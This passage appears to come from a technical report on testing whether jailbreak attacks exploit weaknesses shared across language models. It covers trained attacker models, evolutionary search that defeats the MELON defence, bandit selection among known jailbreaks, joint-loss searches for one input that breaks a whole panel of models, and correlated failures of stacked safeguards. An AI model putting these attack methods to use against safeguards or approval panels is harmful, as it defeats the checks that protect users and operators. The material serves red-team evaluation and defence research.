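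One of their experiments shows how much an algorithm's success rate can rise when attackers adapt it to a defence. The defence, called MELON, runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON flags them as caused by an injected instruction. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attackers supplied a description of it. Both attacks used the same algorithm, but whether they used the same method depends on whether the attacker's knowledge counts as part of the method.

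### Levels of sameness

Claims that "the same attack" works on several models can be sorted by how much stays fixed:

| Level | What stays the same for every model | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The wording around the harmful request | The request |
| Strategy | The idea, such as role-play | All of the wording |
| Trained attacker | An attacker model after its training | The prompts it writes in reply to the target |
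| Fixed algorithm | The search procedure, settings and budget | Whatever exploits it finds |
| Algorithm tuned per target | The general loop | Settings, scoring, training and knowledge of the target |
| Any skilled attacker | The goal | Everything else |

A template test is close to a transfer test because every model receives the same prompts. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Fifty of the prompts disguised the request with a cipher, unusual spelling or another language. By the main judge's count, the success rate of these fifty was between 56% and 72% on every model. This is only tentative evidence of a common weakness, because the judge counted partial and heavily qualified answers as successes. It rated only 7.1% of the answers as fully harmful,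 and the researchers have not yet checked its ratings against human labels.

Comparing models by attack strategy gives less specific evidence. Role-play was the most productive of the three strategies that Chao and colleagues gave PAIR's attacker model, which found 82 exploits for Vicuna using role-play alone. A similar score on another model would show only that role-play is a good way to search for exploits on that model too.

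A fixed algorithm can succeed on every model by doing something different on each. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with 70 known jailbreaks and doesn't know which will work. The attacker uses a bandit algorithm, which first picks jailbreaks at random and then, based on the result of each request, gradually gives more weight to the ones that succeed. Trying 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take 100,000 queries, but the bandit needs only a few queries per request.

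After training on about 9,000 requests, the attack had an average success rate of up to 97% on 1,239 new requests across 15 open models. The same algorithm selected different jailbreaks for different models, including some that an attacker would not have thought to choose. Its success shows that every model was vulnerable to at least one of the 70 jailbreaks, but not that they all had the same weakness.

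In the broadest version of this test, the only thing held constant across models is that skilled people try to break them. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies reports that a specialist team had broken every frontier model it tested, although the attacks had become much harder to develop. This result matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to rely on safeguards, but it is weak evidence that two models share a flaw, because the team could use a new technique on each.

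### Why broad methods say less about a shared flaw

A simple calculation shows how the evidence weakens. Suppose that a method has *k* distinct attacks to draw on, and that each has an independent 10% chance of working on a given model. The chance that at least one works is

*P* = 1 − 0.9^*k*.

The method breaks each model with probability *P*. At one extreme, models A and B have identical weaknesses, so whatever breaks A also breaks B, and the method breaks both with probability *P*. At the other extreme, their weaknesses are independent, and the method breaks both with probability *P*². Learning that it broke both therefore multiplies the odds of identical rather than independent weaknesses by *P*/*P*², or 1/*P*.

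| Distinct attacks in the method | Chance of breaking one model | Chance of breaking both if weaknesses are independent | Factor by which breaking both raises the odds of identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 42% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 96% | 92% | 1.04 |

If a single template breaks both models, that is substantial evidence of a common weakness. A method with 30 attacks to choose from would probably break both even if they had no weakness in common, so its success is almost no evidence of one. Real models lie between the two extremes, but it is still true that the more ways a method has to succeed, the weaker the evidence its success on every model provides of a common weakness.

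Testers can recover much of the lost information by recording which attacks worked. With 30 attacks, an average of three would work on each model. The expected overlap would be three if the models had identical weaknesses, but only 0.3 if their weaknesses were independent. Testers can also look for repeated patterns in the exploits, which suggest a common weakness more strongly than the success rates do. For example, Nasr and colleagues observed that most of their reinforcement-learning attacks on models trained to resist known attacks imitated system-level instructions.

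The broad result still matters where an attacker can address each model separately and needs only some flaw in each.

### Attackers trained on one model and tried on others

When the attacker is trained, the "method" includes both the training procedure and the attacker model it produces. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in a procedure they called TRACE, to train a small attacker model with three billion parameters. The attacker held conversations of up to five turns with a target model and received a higher reward the more harmful the target's final answer was. TRACE's main innovation is to estimate which turns contributed to the result, so that the attacker doesn't learn from turns that made no difference.

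They trained attackers on different targets and tried each one on models it had not met in training.

| Trained on | Success on its training targets | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 90% (Qwen2.5 7B) |

The TRACE attacker trained on Qwen works on Qwen but fails more often than not on Llama and gpt-oss. When the training procedure is rerun on each of those two models, the attack works about 80% of the time. Reports that TRACE "transfers poorly" and that it "works on every model" could therefore both be accurate, depending on whether "TRACE" means the trained attacker or the training procedure.

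The 42% success rate reflects partial transfer. Before any training, the same attacker model succeeded about 22% of the time on Llama and gpt-oss. Training on Qwen raised this by 20 percentage points, while training on the targets themselves raised it by nearly 60, so about a third of the benefit carried over to models the attacker had not trained against.

The trained attacker writes new prompts for each target and reacts to its answers, so its success on a new model shows that similar tactics work there, not that the same exploit does. He and colleagues saw some differences in tactics between models. An attack could recover after an early refusal on Qwen but rarely did on gpt-oss, so an attacker needed to begin more cautiously on gpt-oss.

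Attacks developed on harder models worked better on other models than attacks developed on an easy one, as in the 2026 injection competition. He and colleagues suggest that the attacker model learns less from a weaker target. An attacker that can succeed on Qwen with crude tactics doesn't have to learn the subtler ones that gpt-oss requires. If that is right, the drop from 91% to 42% reflects what the attacker practised more than differences between the models' weaknesses.

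The attacker trained on both Llama and gpt-oss supports this explanation. It succeeded on Qwen about as often as the attacker trained on Qwen did. It also broke GPT-4o on 97% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93%, although it had five attempts per request and a different judge scored the results. Testers who want to know whether models share a susceptibility to trained attackers should therefore train on more than one source model. They should also include the untrained attacker as a baseline, since even a poor attacker will score high against an easy target.

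### What to fix before testing

Testers have to decide which level of sameness they are testing before they see results, and then hold the corresponding choices constant. For a fixed algorithm, these include the attacker model and its instructions. When Chao and colleagues attacked Vicuna with PAIR, success ranged from 69% to 88% depending on which of three models wrote the prompts. Two identically described runs with the best of these attacker models gave 88% and 93%. A five-point difference between two targets may therefore be just variation between runs, so testers should restart the search several times on each model.

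Testers should choose the method's settings without using the models under comparison, for example by using a third model and a separate list of requests. If they adjust the method until it works well on model A and then rerun it on B, the method is fitted to A. Mehrotra and colleagues took a similar precaution by writing 123 additional requests only after finishing their experiments on the first 50. The target models' settings need the same attention, including the exact version, the system prompt, the randomness of the responses and their maximum length.

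Every model should have the same maximum budget, with the success rate reported at several points below it. The average number of queries per success can mislead because it leaves out searches that used the whole budget and found nothing. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of behaviours with Claude 1, compared with 48% with GPT-4, even though its successes took fewer queries on average with Claude 1 (13.7) than with GPT-4 (23.7).

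The way answers are judged can create or hide a difference between models. Niloy and Rahaman first used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases, which gave attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1. When a model judged the content of the same answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. One cause was that the program recognised refusals containing a straight apostrophe but missed those with a curly one, which made up 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 answers.

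More capable judges also disagree. Changing the judge to GPT-4o lowered the success rate of He and colleagues' attacker trained on two models from 84% to 70% on Llama 3.1, but left it at 90% on Qwen. Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with four families of techniques and 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. If each judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly flag only 2.8%. If they all made the same mistakes, the panel would do no better than one judge. Judge panels thus depend on the same assumption of independence that the test is meant to examine, and the best check on that assumption is a sample of human labels.

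The judge that guides a search should not be the only one to certify its results. If the search stops at the first apparent success, every query adds a chance of stopping on a judging error. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a search of 100 queries will report a false success 87% of the time. A larger budget or a harder target increases this risk because the search lasts longer. Nasr and colleagues also warn that a search can end up exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should replay each exploit and give the answers to a second judge. The plan should state whether the search resumes, within the same budget, if the second judge does not confirm the success.

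The stopping rule must also apply to the testers' own decisions. Allowing more queries or trying a better attacker only on a model that resists turns a fixed algorithm into one tuned per target. This is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses, but a team that continues until the last model breaks will always conclude that its method breaks every model. If testers improve the method partway through, they need to rerun the new version on all the models, including those the old version had already broken.

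## Searching for one exploit that breaks several models

Transfer tests and reruns both look for exploits against one model at a time. When several models read the same input, as when a panel of models must approve a payment, an attacker can search for one input that breaks them all. A low transfer rate is weak evidence that no such input exists, because a search on model A doesn't test its inputs on model B.

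Suppose that a million inputs break model A and 1,000 of them also break model B. If the search on A is equally likely to return any of the million, a tester who collects 100 exploits has about a 90% chance of finding none that transfers to B, even though 1,000 exist.

### The joint objective

GCG looks for an input that gives one model a low loss. To search *M* models together, the attacker adds up their losses:

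*L*_joint(*x*) = *L*₁(*x*) + *L*₂(*x*) + … + *L*_M(*x*), where *L*_m(*x*) = −log *p*_m(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer the attacker wants, and *p*_m is the probability that model *m* gives that answer. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the input with the lowest joint loss is the one with the highest product of the models' probabilities. An input that works on A but has no effect on B scores badly, so the search tries other inputs. The joint loss can still fall while one model resists the attack, so the tester has to check the final input on every model.

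This search needs more access than a transfer attack. If it uses gradients, the attacker must have the weights of every model in the set. A search based only on replies, like PAIR or TAP, could also use a joint score, but the attacker would have to send each candidate to every model.

### One image against eight models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a transfer test, reruns and a joint search on the same kind of model. They studied more than 40 open vision-language models, most of which join a ready-made image component to a ready-made language model. For each attack, they adjusted an image's pixels until a model given the image and a harmful request was likely to give a harmful and useful answer. They optimised each image over many requests and tested it on new ones. Claude 3 Opus scored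 how harmful and helpful the answers were.

They first attacked 30 models one at a time. The search always succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But the resulting images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image component or the same language model.

They then formed three sets of eight models and optimised a single image for each set, using the joint loss. Each image broke all eight models in its set and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, and the search reached the same final loss. Running the search for much longer did not make the images transfer.

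| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Transfer: an image from one model, tried on others | Little or no effect, except on close relatives |
| Rerun: a fresh search on each model | Broke all 30 |
| Joint search: one image for eight models | Broke all eight, in each of three sets |

Each joint step needs a gradient from all eight models, so the computing required should grow roughly in line with the number of models. That increase is modest compared with guessing inputs at random. If each model independently broke on one input in 100, an attacker would need 100 guesses on average to find an input that breaks one model, and 10¹⁶ to find one that breaks all eight.

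A tester who ran only the transfer test would have concluded that these models share almost no exploits. But if the eight models formed a panel, the seven extra models would add very little protection against an attacker who had all their weights. The joint exploits also don't show a weakness common to all vision-language models, since the image failed on models outside each set.

Images did transfer between some closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical weights and trained on the same data, but three also trained on additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the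 same model. The effect shrank as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the model's 30% without an attack. Images did not transfer at all to a model that started from the same components but trained in two stages instead of one.

Attackers can also use closely related models to break a model that they did not optimise the exploit on. From a group of nine related models, the researchers chose one as the target and optimised images on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved as the number rose, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. The exception was again the model trained in two stages, where optimising on all eight of the others did not help. A firm that fine-tunes a popular open model and keeps the result private may therefore be exposed if attackers can download many similar versions.

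Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that joint search was easy because an image gives the attacker so much freedom. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different images. A 20-token GCG suffix allows only about 10^100. Suppose, for illustration, that each model breaks on one input in 10^10, independently of the others. About 10^20 suffixes would then break eight models at once, and only about one would break ten, but an enormous number of images would still break all ten. The same freedom could explain why the images failed on other models, since a search with so many solutions can easily end on one that works only on the models it targeted. Gupta and colleagues' explanation, that an image acts more like an attack on a model's internal representation, is compatible with this.

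The researchers claim only that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable images, not that none exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches. They also note that building a vision-language model can accidentally remove the language model's safety training. Their targets may therefore have been unusually easy to break, and a joint search against well-defended models could be much harder.

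### Text and closed models

Text is harder to search than images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only replace a word or leave it alone. Zou and colleagues nevertheless used a joint objective for their 2023 suffixes, adding the losses of two Vicuna models and, in another run, two Guanaco models as well. They limited the size of each gradient before adding it to the others, and included a new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

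GCG can add several models' gradients directly only if the models share a tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the gradients refer to different lists of possible tokens. Models from different companies often use different tokenizers, so an attacker would need another way to combine the searches.

Gupta and colleagues built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the same suite that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used, so their results are a closer comparison with the image experiment. The suffixes succeeded about as often on the most vulnerable of the other models as on the two models used in the search. So joint exploits can exist in text for at least some pairs of models, and these suffixes sometimes transferred when images had not. Neither team showed that a text search can break eight models as easily as an image search can.

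Adding models to the search had mixed results. Including Guanaco made the suffix far more successful on Claude 1 but less successful on GPT-4. In the second half of the four-model search, success on models outside the set declined even though the joint loss kept falling slightly. A joint search can therefore overfit to the models it includes.

An attacker could also try to build a joint exploit by combining several exploits in one input. Zou and colleagues tested something similar by joining three suffixes into one. Success rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4 and from 36.1% to 14.4% on PaLM 2. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification. This is only a partial test because the three suffixes had not each been written for a different model, but it shows that exploits can interfere with one another.

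Outsiders can't run the gradient-based search on closed models. They can optimise on open models and hope the result transfers, but the near-perfect transfer in the image experiment required eight close relatives of the target, which outsiders are unlikely to have for a current Claude or GPT model. The image results therefore apply most directly to a panel of open models. Closed models can still be vulnerable to joint exploits. In the 2026 injection competition, exploits that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, although the organisers had not asked for attacks that would break several models.

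### Image ensembles trained to resist transfer

Researchers had already spent years on this problem with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "truck". The attacker changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier choose the wrong category. A natural defence is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers. But as early as 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* described successful attacks on combined defences, including two whose parts were designed to complement one another.

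Researchers next tried training the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) aimed to reduce the overlap between the sets of inputs that fool each member. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) rewarded members for agreeing on the right category while spreading their remaining probability over different wrong ones. If one member ranks "frog" second for a picture of a dog and another ranks "truck" second, a change that pushes the first member towards "frog" is less likely to fool the other.

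Pang and colleagues trained three classifiers in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Attacks transferred less well between these classifiers than between the members of an ordinary ensemble. When the researchers attacked their ensemble as a whole with ε = 0.01, it still classified 48.4% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble.

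A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same trained ensemble with the same ε in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They suspected that the original attack, which took only ten small steps, had stopped too early.

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Original attack, ten steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
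| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that attack | 0% |

The classifiers were the same in every row, so most of the apparent robustness came from a weak search. Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble whose members each learned a different yes-or-no task, cutting its accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. A third ensemble combined classifiers that stored their numbers with different precision. An attack on the plain average of its members' outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

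Some later ensembles resisted attack better. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) attacked four types of diversity-trained ensemble, again with ε = 0.01. One type, DVERGE, trains each member on attacks against the others. Another is TRS. *TRS* (2021) proves that making the members' gradients point in different directions is not enough to keep transfer low, so the method also smooths their responses to small changes.

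| Training method | Three members: accuracy before and after the new attack | Eight members: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 29.1% → 0.3% | 20.2% → 1.3% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 19.5% → 0.5% | 56.3% → 27.4% |
| TRS | 19.7% → 7.6% | 23.6% → 15.6% |
| DVERGE | 47.4% → 25.3% | 59.6% → 55.6% |

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost only four percentage points, so diversity training did not always give a false sense of security. But with pixel changes of up to 0.02, the attack reduced most of the ensembles to near-zero accuracy.

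The new attack by Yu and colleagues succeeded partly because, at each point in the search, it gave more weight to the members whose outputs most influenced the ensemble's decision. When classifiers have different weaknesses, a change that would fool one can undo the progress made on another, so weighting them all equally may stall the search.

They also found that an ensemble can give the wrong answer while most of its members are still right. If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a few very confident mistakes can outweigh several less confident correct answers. An ensemble accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't show that one picture fooled every member. A payment panel that requires unanimous approval is harder to beat than an ensemble that averages, but these experiments don't measure how much harder.

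### When a joint exploit is costly or missing

A joint exploit has to meet more conditions than an exploit for one model, so it may take longer to find or may not exist. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) measured how often one altered picture fooled all four classifiers they attacked. The classifiers had different designs, and all had been trained on attacks to make them harder to fool. Each pixel could change by up to 0.031.

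A search that weighted the four classifiers equally fooled each one on about 48% of pictures, and all four at once on 28%. A better search raised the joint rate to 38% by concentrating on whichever classifiers it had not yet fooled. This search fooled each classifier on at least 49% of pictures, so requiring one picture to fool all four made the attack harder. But the requirement gave much less protection than it would have if the classifiers failed independently. With independent failure rates of 48%, all four would fail together on only about 5% of pictures.

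Mixing designs gave little extra protection in this experiment. When Bui and colleagues replaced the four classifiers with four that shared one design, the better search fooled all four on 41% of pictures, compared with 38% for the mixed set. The classifiers in the uniform set were also easier to fool individually, which may account for the difference.

The choice of search mattered more. One method was designed to improve the attack on all four classifiers equally, but it concentrated on one, EfficientNet. It fooled EfficientNet on 56% of pictures but all four on only 25%. A tester who used this method alone would have thought that a third of the pictures that can fool all four were safe.

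An ensemble's robustness may depend more on how its members are trained than on how many it has. *CARE* (2024), which evaluates ensembles of security classifiers, found that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple ensembles, but ensembles trained on a combination of attacks can resist them.

One very strong model may also prevent a joint exploit by itself. The system would then be just as safe against this attack without the other models, so the diversity of the set would not be what protects it. A tester can check for this by searching for exploits against the strong model alone. Any that turn up are also worth trying on the other models.

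### Reporting a failed joint search

A failed joint search means little without evidence that it could have succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues spotted a faulty test because the ensemble with the yes-or-no tasks had kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that size, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, so accuracy should have fallen to chance. An unstable calculation had given the search misleading directions.

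Testers of chat models can make a similar check by running their joint search on two close relatives that are known to share an exploit. If the search fails there too, its failure on the real set is uninformative. They should also report:

- **Separate searches:** how often the same method broke each model alone, with the same budget for that model.
- **Partial success:** the largest number of models that any one input broke, and which models withstood it. An input that breaks seven of eight models would still defeat a panel that decides by majority.
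- **Access and weighting:** whether the search used weights or only replies, and how it combined the models' scores.
- **Effort:** the total budget, the number of restarts, and whether success was still rising when the search stopped.
- **Other methods:** the result of at least one substantially different search. Tramèr and colleagues warn that several near-identical attacks are likely to fail together.

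With invented numbers, a useful report might read: "Separate searches broke each of the three models on at least 60 of 100 behaviours. We also ran two different joint searches, with five restarts and 1,000 queries to each model per behaviour, and neither found an input that broke more than two models. As a check, we ran both joint searches on a pair of related models, and both found joint exploits."

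## Separating shared weakness from requests that are easy everywhere

Two models can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw. Almost any model will answer certain borderline requests after a little persuasion, while every developer trains hard against requests for help with nerve agents. If a test set contains both kinds, the models will tend to fail on the same borderline requests, just as two students who have never met tend to get the same exam questions wrong. When two models fail together more often than independence predicts, testers therefore have to work out how much of the excess arises because some requests are easier than others on any model.

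### How varying difficulty produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out this effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their derivation also applies to models. Let θ be the probability that a request breaks a model, and suppose that it is the same for both models. Suppose also that for any one request the models fail independently, so that both fail with probability θ × θ. For a request drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over the list:

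P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average of θ, and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much θ differs between requests. Assuming independence across the whole list gives a prediction of (E[θ])², which is too low whenever θ varies, because Var(θ) is then positive.

For example, suppose that θ is 0.2 for half the requests and 0 for the other half. Each model fails on 10% of requests, so if their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Both actually fail on 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02, or 2%. When the first model fails, the request must come from the half where θ is 0.2, and the second model fails on 20% of those requests rather than its overall 10%.

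Sorting the requests by difficulty removes the excess in shared failures. Within the easier half, each model fails on 20% of requests and both fail on 4%, the rate expected if their failures were independent (0.2 × 0.2). If a tester found that both failed on 10% of that half, the difference in difficulty between the two halves could not explain it.

Ignoring difficulty can cause very large errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0034% of uses, but they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a system that decides by majority needs 17 programs to reach the failure rate that five would achieve if they failed independently.

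In the extreme case, 10% of requests break every model every time and the rest never break any. The failures of any two models then have a correlation of 1, even though the models do not influence each other and neither has a flaw that other models lack.

The word "difficulty" is also ambiguous in that case. Eckhardt and Lee define θ as the share of a whole population of programs that would fail on an input, whatever the reason. A request may break most models because it looks harmless, or because developers use similar training data and leave the same gap. Both make the request easy everywhere, and a statistical adjustment for difficulty removes both. The adjustment can still show whether two models fail together more than models in general do. If they do, replacing one of them may help, whereas replacing a model will not help much against a request that is easy everywhere. For a panel already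 in use, a joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause, so a firm should never adjust for difficulty when it estimates how often its own panel will fail.

### When models find different requests difficult

Two models need not have the same θ for each request. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier result to programs developed by different methods. Writing θ_A and θ_B for the two probabilities gives the covariance formula already used for intrusion detectors:

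P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can also be negative, if the requests that break one model tend not to break the other. In the example above, suppose model A fails 20% of the time on the first half of the list and never on the second, while model B does the reverse. Each still fails on 10% of requests, but they never fail on the same request.

Negative covariance seems to be rare. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment that produced it, which they call rather contrived. But how positive the covariance is also matters. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), programs written by language models failed on different test cases from programs written by people. Pairing a model's program with a person's improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on three tasks. Making the language model's output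 more random did not change these factors. It made the model's programs differ from one another, but it did not make the model's typical mistakes any more or less like the human ones.

### Programs written by separate teams

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

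Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, a difference of about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it. Similar teaching could not fully explain it either, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had identified involved students from both universities.

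Programs with the same flaw do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Two other students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and those 37 inputs were all among the 231.

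Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The count of 1,255 shows only that the failures were not independent over random inputs, so it cannot be used to choose between these explanations.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents that ran models from several companies. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed their own specification for the common faults they found. An unclear task can therefore make separately built systems fail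 together, and an unclear request on a list of harmful behaviours could do the same.

Redundancy helped in both experiments even though the failures were dependent. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority voting among three of the students' programs was on average ten times as reliable as a single program. For the agents' programs, redundancy reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

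Language models show the same pattern when they answer questions instead of writing programs. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. After the average error on a question was subtracted, the remaining errors in separate answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.827, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Answers to a randomly drawn question were therefore strongly dependent, even though they were independent given the question.

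*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models acting as judges all disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, when far fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The paper rejects independence but does not infer a common flaw, because some items may be harder to judge.

### Seven safeguards and repeated attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed designed their experiment to separate these explanations. The seven safeguards they placed around a chat model were:

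- a filter for improbable text
- a simpler statistic for unusual tokens
- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two detectors that read the chat model's activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a wrapper that sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and returns a response from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply

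The researchers tested 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna 7B, their main chat model, and repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. The attack was an evolutionary search that combines stock sentences to frame a request, and it took each safeguard into account. They ran it separately against each safeguard and the undefended model, three times each with different random seeds.

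On the undefended Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. The researchers compared the lists of successes from different runs and found correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. By the joint-failure identity, two runs would both succeed on about 67 of the 100 behaviours, compared with 55 if they were independent. This correlation arises because some behaviours are easier to obtain from Vicuna than others. It cannot come from a weakness that two safeguards share, because no safeguard was present.

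The 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.488 to 0.646. Only five of these pairs exceeded the comparison value of 0.620, the highest by just 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. These correlations are therefore not good evidence of common weaknesses. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, because that model blocked nearly everything and its results hardly varied.

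Alotaibi and Ahmed also adjusted for difficulty directly. They scored each behaviour by how often the attack elicited it from the undefended model, then recalculated the correlations between safeguards, controlling for this score. The average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% drop. The score is a rough measure of difficulty because it is based on only three runs, so some of the remaining correlation may still be due to difficulty.

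Their second method was a statistical model with a term for each safeguard and a term for each behaviour:

log-odds that behaviour *i* gets past safeguard *d* = α_d + u_i

A higher α_d means a weaker safeguard, and a higher u_i means an easier behaviour. The model has no term for pairs of safeguards, so it assumes that, for a given behaviour, safeguards fail independently. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the 0.585 observed.

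The experiment did not detect a common weakness beyond the difficulty of the behaviours, but the intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a modest one. The results therefore do not show that the safeguards are independent. The test was also less informative than one would expect from the number of pairs, because a safeguard that has no effect leaves the underlying model's weaknesses unchanged, and five of the six safeguards other than the guard model did not measurably reduce the attack's success.

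A second attack, in which an attacker model rewrote its prompts based on the replies, gave a similar result. It tried about 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search. Two runs on the undefended Vicuna correlated at 0.296, and the most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this by 0.030. But the guard model, which had let through 3% of the first attack, let through 19% of the second. The stock sentences apparently made the first attack easy for the guard model to detect, while the attacker model found wordings that looked harmless. The choice of attack can therefore affect how strong a safeguard appears and which others it seems to fail with.

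### Safeguards that did nothing

The main comparison tested each safeguard with prompts tuned against it. To see whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all eight searches and sent each one to every safeguard and to the undefended model.

Neither the filter for improbable text nor the early-layer detector blocked a single prompt, so Vicuna's own response came through every time. Their correlation of 1.000 would normally mean that they have identical weaknesses, but here it arose because both gave the same results as the undefended model.

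| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Correlation with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer detector | 0 | 1.000 |
| Unusual-token statistic | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer detector | 30 | 0.942 |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 0 | 0.645 |
| Wrapper with garbled copies | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 |

The system prompt and the wrapper blocked nothing directly, but they changed the chat model's responses. The correlations between pairs of safeguards are nearly determined by the other correlations in the table. When at most one safeguard in a pair changed the response, the correlation between the two was within 0.040 of the lower of their correlations with the undefended model. A tester who left out the undefended model would have wrongly concluded that inactive safeguards shared a weakness.

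The filter did block every prompt that carried a GCG suffix, because such suffixes look like gibberish, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts from the evolutionary search. A high block rate also does not prove that a safeguard helps. On Llama 2, the middle-layer detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and the defended model's results still correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

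Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this cross-test only once, so they could not compare it with the variation between runs.

### The assembled system

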